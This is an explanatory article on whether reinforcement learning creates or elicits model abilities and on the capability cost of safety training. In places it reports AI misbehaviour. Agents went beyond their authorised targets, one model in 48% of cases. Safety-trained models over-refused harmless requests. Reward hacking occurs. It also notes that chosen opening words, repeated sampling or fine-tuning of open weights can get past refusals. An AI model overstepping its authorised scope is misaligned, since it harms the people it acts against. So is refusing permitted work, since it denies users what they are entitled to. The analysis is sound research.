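Post-training helped on another task, in which models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training largely corrected this. Someone who saw only the answers would think these models had gained an ability, although the base models already contained the information.

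Laubrock also combined parts of base and fine-tuned models to find where the change occurred. In the Apertus model, the base version scored 62% on textbook summaries. When the first 8 of its 32 layers came from the fine-tuned version, the score fell to 36%, below the fine-tuned version's own 49%. In a second experiment, Laubrock swapped the two versions' internal activity halfway through the network. Swapping it at the words of the text made almost no difference, while swapping it at the question that followed transferred the whole difference between the versions. Post-training had mainly changed how the model used the text to answer the question, although the representation of the text also mattered in Apertus's lower layers. Laubrock considers the findings about the text's representation largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but notes that the changes were not confined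 to the final layers.

A small amount of training data could set the direction of the change. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The models became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but they tended to rank chat messages the wrong way round. Some features that mark a news article as AI-written are more common in human-written chat messages than in AI-written ones, so the correct news labels had taught the models a rule that was misleading for chat.

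## Whether training and prompting create abilities or bring out existing ones

Very small updates and Laubrock's probes both suggest that post-training mostly changes how a model uses what it already contains. They don't settle whether training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mainly over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model answers a question several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the correct answers more likely.

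The most common version is called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares a group of answers to the same question. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative advantage. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

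The reward contains no solution, so the model has to produce a correct answer by itself before training can reinforce it. This makes it plausible that training only brings out abilities the model already had.

### One attempt or many

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all problems, which is the formula for a search with a perfect verifier. With k = 1, it measures how reliably the model solves problems, and with a large k it comes closer to measuring how many it can solve at all.

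Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with their trained versions across several model families, sizes and training methods. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already had all of the trained models' reasoning paths, and that the trained models had lost some paths to correct answers.

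In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition mathematics and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
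| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it solves 50 of them 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt rises from 5% to 40%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* explains the results of Yue and colleagues this way.

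The interpretation of these results depends on how unlikely an answer can be and still count as present in the base model. Harding and Sharadin's random program UNIFORM would also solve every AIME problem eventually, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics. Training clearly made Qwen3-4B more useful to someone with a fixed budget, because one attempt by the trained model was worth almost four by the base model. A user of the base model would also need a way to pick out the correct answer.

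### Right answers by luck

Lucky guesses could account for part of the base models' success at high k, so a high pass@k doesn't prove that a model can reason its way to an answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. A model that had narrowed the answer down to 20 numbers and guessed among them 256 times would almost certainly succeed.

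Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, introduced a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@k. It counts a correct answer only if a second language model approves the chain of thought, the reasoning that leads up to the answer. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version of the same model on five mathematics benchmarks. The base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The trained model scored well even when its reasoning had to pass several separate checks, so training seems to have improved the reasoning as well as the odds of a correct answer.

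The stricter measure makes less difference for newer models. According to *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), its average gap from ordinary pass@k shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models, though the scores also depended on technical settings such as token limits. The two measures have to converge when a model's answers are mostly right. For example, if a model is right on 60% of attempts and the judge rejects half of its correct solutions, at least one of 16 attempts will still be approved 99.7% of the time. Luck is therefore a more serious objection for weak models and hard problems with short answers, which many of the experiments in this dispute used.

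### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also investigated which of the trained model's choices matter. They ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text:

1. Both models rank the possible next tokens.
2. If their top choices agree, the base model picks the next token by its usual random sampling.
3. If their top choices differ, the program uses the trained model's top choice.
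4. Both models continue from the text as it now stands.

In the main run, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The combined system reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of that gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%), although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. On MATH-500, an easier set of 500 problems, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

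Every answer from the combined system began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore tested the effect of that word by itself, as well as several other interventions.

| Help for the base model | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
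| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| The trained model's choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| *Trained model alone, for comparison* | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so it can only have brought out an ability the base model already had. The exact share is uncertain because "Alright, I" scored only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs.

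Other prompts do supply knowledge, like the hacking manual in Sharkey and colleagues' example. The result with "Alright" shows only that better performance after prompting doesn't prove the prompt supplied knowledge.

The later tokens contributed more than the opening. Their effect depended on having a suitable token in the right place, and no simple rule reproduced it. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often just before checking its work, while the base model wrote it about 0.3 times. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places made it worse, and doing so after an "Alright" opening cut its accuracy to 0.3%. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

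The trained model supplies only 4% of the tokens but guides more of the answer than that. It has to read the whole text and choose a token at every step so that the program can tell where the two models disagree. Each token it supplies also affects everything written after it. Answers from the combined system averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

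The amount of information is not small either. Recording which 4% of 6,217 positions to change takes about 1,500 bits per answer if nothing helps to predict them, and recording the replacement tokens takes additional bits. By comparison, the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained with TinyLoRA take up 208 bits, and the same numbers are used for every problem. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the base model's confidence already indicates where training changed its choices most, so the difficulty is choosing the right token at those positions.

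Given 256 attempts at each problem, the combined system also solved more problems than either model alone, reaching 67.5%, a lead of about six points. The lead is statistically significant over the trained model and falls just short of significance over the base model. The trained model's answers tend to resemble each other, which limits the benefit of extra attempts, while the combined system keeps more of the base model's variety. A trained model's score over many attempts can therefore understate how useful its choices are. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that their results don't show that training created any new reasoning path.

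### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's most probable answers even more probable, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. A language model assigns a probability p(x) to every complete answer x, and power sampling draws answers in proportion to

p(x)^α

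Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, the probabilities become 87%, 11% and 2%.

Power sampling has a different effect from lowering the temperature, a setting developers often use to sharpen the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose one opening word leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling chooses the first opening 57% of the time, because it leads to the most probable answer. Sharpening token by token chooses it only 31% of the time.

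No computer can go through all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point in the answer so far and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a random rule that favours text to which the model assigns a higher probability. The program repeats this rewriting and selection ten times before adding the next block, and it never checks whether an answer is correct.

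The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

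Power sampling nearly matched the trained model on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, but it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens. Lowering the temperature, without the new method, was enough for about three quarters of the improvement on MATH500. Karan and Du also observed that the trained model's answers were concentrated among those most probable under the base model, which supports the view that training sharpens the base model's existing distribution.

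The method did much worse in tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 points, while training raised it by 13.3. It brought no consistent improvement on AIME. Their baseline already used a lowered temperature, so there was less to gain.

The approximation may have failed, so this doesn't refute the idea of sharpening. The AIME answers could run to 8,192 tokens, while Karan and Du had limited theirs to 3,072. With power sampling, the share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Still, nobody has shown that sharpening alone can reproduce what training achieves on problems this hard.

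### When training extends a model's reach

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new when nobody knows exactly what a model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch, each on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems with two to ten operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

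On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning then raised the success rate with one attempt, but never with 128. On longer problems, it also raised the success rate with 128 attempts, by up to 42%, if the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only if pre-training has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning difficult but sometimes solvable.

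They also tested whether a skill carries over to a new setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the skill over if the simplest problems in the new setting had made up at least 1% of the pre-training data, but failed if they had made up 0.1% or none of it.

These results help explain why the studies conflict. Studies that found no gain when models were allowed many attempts mostly used ordinary mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers well, while those that found large gains tended to use artificial tasks that pre-training had hardly covered. It is uncertain whether the same thresholds apply to models thousands of times larger.

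*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes one way practice on easy tasks can make harder ones possible. The researchers trained models on single operations in four invented symbol systems. In one of them, a model adds groups of letters, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. They then tested the models on chains of two to five operations. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 16.8% of the time.

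After training, 22.6% of the chains that the base models had failed on all 128 attempts were solved in at least one of eight attempts. The average success rate on these chains was about 60%. The paper calls this a genuinely new capability, and it is one for anyone who can make only a limited number of attempts. But a base model with a 0.24% chance of solving a chain could already solve it with 95% probability given around 1,200 attempts. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously mastered.

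Problems that a model rarely or never solves are harder to use for training. If a model has a 1% chance of success, all eight answers in a group will be wrong 92% of the time, and the advantages will all be zero. To get around this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They chose ten problems that it had solved only after many attempts and ten that it had not solved at all, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran the whole process three times.

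Across five models, training with a curriculum of hints raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning without hints lowered it by 0.5. The base models had failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but judging by the totals, they could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before.

Some of this gain may reflect the test conditions. Before training, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the 2025 problems within 256 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 68% for the base version of Qwen3-8B on AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. If a tight limit on answer length, or something like it, held the models back, the worked solutions may have helped partly by showing them how to answer within it. The solutions also contained methods, so whatever new ability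 the models gained did not come from the reward alone.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that short training mostly taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to put its answers in the required format, while longer training also led it to answer more questions correctly. After short training, its score under strict marking, which required that format, rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share of correct answers in any format changed much less. The researchers identified the patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, many of which concerned things like line breaks and mathematical symbols. Adding these patterns to the untrained model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%. When they continued training for 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

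A separate test used 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. For these problems, training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The later gain in the other model may be different, but a higher score on one attempt can't show whether that model could already have solved the newly solved problems with more attempts.

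### The same weights in two harnesses

Guidance can also act through a harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which AI systems must figure out how unfamiliar games work. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapter produced the better result and cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In comparable runs that succeeded in both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer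 tokens.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation.

Neither new weights nor a bigger budget can explain the 37-point difference. The adapter saves the model from repeating work it has already done. Whether it adds ability or removes an obstacle depends on which harness counts as part of the base system. Pass@k has the same weakness, because a base model that fails 256 times with a bare prompt might succeed in a better setup.

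### Rewards for safe behaviour

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models safer, as in Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment. The method is the same, except that a model, not a program, scores the replies. None of the experiments on mathematics used safety rewards, so applying their results to safety training is an inference.

One likely similarity is that rewards can reinforce only what a model already does some of the time. If a model helps with a dangerous request on all eight attempts and every reply gets the same low score, it learns nothing about refusing. Developers can add examples of good refusals, much as Cai and colleagues added worked solutions. The same problem arises once nearly all replies are safe. If one reply in 1,000 is still harmful, a group of eight will contain a harmful one less than 1% of the time, so training can rarely correct it.

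The training data of base models contains many refusals, so teaching them when to refuse probably brings out an ability more than it creates one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found alignment training also changes only a few tokens. If a refusal depends mostly on its opening words, as part of the gain on AIME depended on "Alright", someone who can choose those words may be able to prevent the refusal.

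Other safety goals require skill. Writing a long program without security holes takes many correct steps, so a reward that made each step slightly more reliable could greatly improve the whole program. Such a reward would add capability in the same way as a reward for correct mathematics.

A safety reward can also reinforce the right behaviour for the wrong reason, much as an answer checker can reward a lucky guess. A model might learn to refuse any request containing the word "kill", including a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its designers wanted. Rewarding correct steps is harder in safety training, because few safety judgements break down into steps that a program can check.

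Making harmful behaviour rare doesn't make it impossible. If training reduces the share of harmful replies to a request from 20% to 0.1%, an ordinary user is much safer, but an attacker can still repeat the request until the model gives a harmful reply.

After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from safety training, and a result of zero doesn't rule out a low rate.

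## What safety training does to measured capability

To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers can take one model, train it to be safer, and run the same benchmarks before and after. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the difference:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after

A positive result means performance fell, and a negative one means it rose. The result depends on which benchmarks are scored and what else the training included.

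### Early measurements

OpenAI found losses of this kind in 2022, when it trained GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the training lowered scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in.

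In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The training also made the model's confidence in its answers match its accuracy much less closely, a decline that exam scores don't show.

In both cases, the feedback rewarded helpful answers as well as safe ones, so the scores show the combined effect of training for helpfulness and safety.

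### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects these models. They started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct on worked examples of long reasoning. That training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful requests. This is a common pattern. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) conclude that leading reasoning models are often as vulnerable as earlier models, or more so.

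Huang's team fine-tuned s1.1-32B on two alternative sets of 1,000 harmful requests with responses, going through each set five times. In DirectRefusal, which the team made, every response contains the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. The team then tested the fine-tuned models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA) and 1,000 new harmful requests, for which a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

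| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. The model was then worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the share of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% amounts to three problems, but accuracy also fell on the other two tests.

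On the same GPQA test, DirectRefusal lowered the scores of two other reasoning models built on the same chat model, LIMO32B and DeepSeek32B, by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8.1 points but DeepSeek32B's by only 1.0.

Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between safety and reasoning when safety training comes last. The result for LIMO32B doesn't fit this well. Its share of harmful answers was 29.5% before training on SafeChain and 30.5% after. The model lost reasoning ability without becoming any safer, so a gain in safety can't explain the loss.

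The result for DeepSeek32B suggested another explanation. A larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, so they probably resembled what DeepSeek32B would have written itself. Huang and colleagues suspected that such familiar examples do less damage. They also pointed out that SafeChain made DeepSeek32B only a little safer, reducing harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Training examples unlike the model's own text

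A follow-up study, which Huang co-wrote, tested this explanation. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, kept the content of the safety examples but changed the wording:

1. They took an existing set of requests, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. They asked the model they were about to train to restate the reasoning and the answer in its own words.
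3. They went back to the original wording if the new version was longer than 5,000 tokens or commented on the instructions instead of following them.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the result in the usual way.

The main tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's first model. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks. Besides DirectRefusal, Xie and colleagues used R1-ACT, whose examples contain assessments of how harmful each request is, and STAR-1, whose examples contain reasoning based on written policies.

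| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy, original wording | Reasoning accuracy, model's own wording | Gain in points | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 30.2 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 21.2 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 3.4 | 20% |

The gains of 30.2 and 21.2 points are relative to plain fine-tuning. All three models trained on rewritten examples still scored 9 to 16 points lower than they had before training. Their average scores on three tests of safe behaviour rose from 38.3% to above 96%.

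In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many of them the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. However, 600 examples in their original wording had produced only 16.4% accuracy in a separate experiment, so the exact numbers may vary a good deal between training runs.

The best result came when Xie and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on a compressed copy of the model, in smaller steps, instead of changing all the weights. With rewritten examples, the safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's 57.8%. With the original examples, the safety score stayed at exactly 38.3%, so the training seems to have had hardly any effect, and the comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

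### Whether the specification itself has a price

The original and rewritten DirectRefusal examples use the same requests and teach the same rule, which is to refuse harmful requests. Measured capability fell by 39.3 points with the original wording and 9.1 with the new wording, and the loss disappeared when the researchers trained an adapter on the rewritten examples. Because the rule was the same each time, most of the loss must have come from how the researchers taught it.

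Some rules inherently reduce a model's performance. A model that follows a rule against writing software exploits will score badly on a test of writing them, however carefully its developers train it. The model may also have to use tokens to check whether a request is allowed. But neither effect explains why a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests would get worse at mathematics.

Other methods have produced small losses or none:

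- *QA-LIGN* (2025) describes training with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The trained model matched or exceeded an uncensored baseline on benchmarks of school mathematics, science and common sense.
- *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further than rewriting. The model generates its own safety examples after the researchers steer it towards refusing, and the paper reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning.
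- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers a much earlier intervention, in which researchers added text about well-behaved AI to the pre-training data. Average scores fell by 2 to 4 points, and changes in the order of the data may account for some of that.

After reviewing a range of such evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

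### Protecting reasoning during training

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *SAVeR²* that their method eliminates the safety tax by preventing safety training from working against reasoning. They use reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring whether the reasoning considers safety, the response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and the answer is useful. The same training steps also include mathematics, programming and other subjects.

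Each training step changes the weights a little. Let g_s be the direction of change that most improves safety, and g_r the direction that most improves reasoning. If g_s · g_r is negative, a step towards safety would make reasoning worse. The program then replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that works against reasoning. For example, suppose there are only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The dot product is −1, so the program adds (1, 0) to g_s and gets (0, 2). The new direction still improves safety but no longer lowers the first weight, which reasoning depends on.

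Like a control barrier function that keeps a cart away from a wall, this calculation finds the smallest correction that satisfies a constraint. Here the constraint protects the model's ability, and the program corrects the command that pursues safety. The method guarantees no loss of ability only for extremely small steps. In practice, the possible loss grows with the square of the step size.

The table shows the results for three models. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The safety score is the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak attempts.

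| Model size | General ability before | After | Safe responses before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94% | 47.39% | 56.0% | 98.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.50% | 64.82% | 53.2% | 98.4% |
| 14 billion | 73.35% | 73.84% | 56.0% | 100.0% |

Some individual scores fell despite these averages, so "no large loss on average" would be more accurate than "no loss". The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7% to 64.6% on the academic exam MMLU. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

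The practice in mathematics and programming also makes the comparison hard to interpret, because it may have hidden losses from safety training. When Sun and colleagues left this practice out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, almost ten points below its original score, and lost about two points on MATH-500. These figures are closer to the effect of safety training alone.

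Ability benchmarks also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, which makes it less useful even if its mathematics score is unchanged. The safety scores of the 7-billion-parameter model match those of a version that refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests of excessive caution, up from 4.7% before the safety training. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the share fell to 22.3%, while the score on WildJailbreak fell only from 98.4% to 95.6%.

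### When safety training raises scores

Safety training can also raise a model's scores without necessarily making it more capable. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports how one safety training method changed the scores of four small models. The table shows the changes in percentage points on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on MMLU. It also gives the average change with and without TruthfulQA, using three other benchmarks of science and common sense.

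| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average without TruthfulQA | Average with TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +9.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | +14.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +13.8 | −3.2 | −0.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +11.8 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +2.1 |

For three of the four models, the alignment tax is positive if TruthfulQA doesn't count as a test of ability and negative if it does. The comparison by Ren and colleagues supports counting it, since models with more general ability did much better on TruthfulQA. But in these four models, TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points while scores on a broad exam barely changed or fell, so the models can't have learned much about the world in general. More likely, their propensities changed, and they became less inclined to repeat a popular falsehood when they could recognise a more careful answer, which is still a real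 improvement for users.

Willingness to answer can affect scores in the same way. Without access to documents, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it therefore gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Counting only correct answers would make the newer model seem more knowledgeable.

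Answer format also affects measured capability. Du and colleagues found that short training mostly taught a model to present its answers in the required form. In the study by Xie and colleagues, a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 57.4% to 28.7% after reasoning training, although the model became much better at mathematics and science questions. It is unlikely to have lost half its knowledge. The test allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, and a model that thinks at length may often have run out before it reached an answer.

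### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers sometimes release the same model with two sets of safeguards, and comparing the versions can show the effect of the safeguards alone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public in September 2026 and Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved users. The two have the same weights and training, but Fable 5.1 has additional classifiers that block risky requests in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests that the cybersecurity classifiers flag.

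On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice its own standard error, which suggests a real difference but is not enough to measure it precisely. Some of the tasks are in computational biology and could trigger the safeguards. The gap was smaller for the previous pair, Mythos 5 (45%) and Fable 5 (42%), which Anthropic also describes as the same underlying model.

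The difference is much larger where the safeguards intervene every time. Anthropic reports that the classifiers triggered consistently in all its tests of cybersecurity skills, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tests. On one of them, ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 without safeguards produced a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, but its users can't get this performance.

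The safeguards can have little effect on the score where they rarely intervene. Toolathlon tests whether an agent can use ordinary office and business software. Fable 5.1 made 324 attempts and scored 77.8%. Another model took over some or all of the work in 11 attempts, and the classifiers ended four, which counted as failures. If all four had succeeded, the score would have been only 1.2 points higher.

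A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how testers count refusals. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Fable 5 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point difference comes from Opus 4.8's correct answers, so Fable 5 answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself and got at least 89% of those right. The lower score is a poor measure of how much science the model knows, but it accurately describes what someone would get from Fable 5 alone. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains few questions of this kind, Fable 5 scored 75.14% and 74.92% under the two methods.

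These pairs show the effect of filters, not of safety training. To measure the effect of safety training, a developer would have to compare the finished model with a version trained the same way but without the safety examples. Developers make such versions for their own tests. Anthropic has "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards, and used the Mythos 5.1 version to test how well the model could run an influence campaign.

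### Suppressed and removed abilities

A model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. Safety training suppresses an ability if the model stops using it but the weights still encode it, and removes the ability if the weights no longer do. A low score on a test of dangerous skills doesn't show which has happened, because the model fails the test either way.

The distinction matters most when other people can change the model. Anthropic's filters run on computers that Anthropic controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filters or train it further to change its refusals. Researchers have often shown that such training can undo refusals with little change in the model's other abilities.

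Teaching refusal also takes very little. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on only ten examples from each of their three sets:

| Safety examples | Safe responses, ten examples | Safe responses, full set | Harmless requests answered, ten examples | Harmless requests answered, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 51.8% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 30.2% | 49.2% |
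| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 43.8% | 81.2% |

Before safety training, the model gave safe responses 38.3% of the time and answered all the harmless requests. Ten examples can't cover every kind of harm, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed to recognise harmful requests. But after training on the ten examples, it also refused about half or more of the harmless requests in this test, which sound dangerous. The full R1-ACT set worked better, probably because it teaches the model to judge each case before it answers and includes harmless requests, while the ten examples taken from it were all harmful requests.

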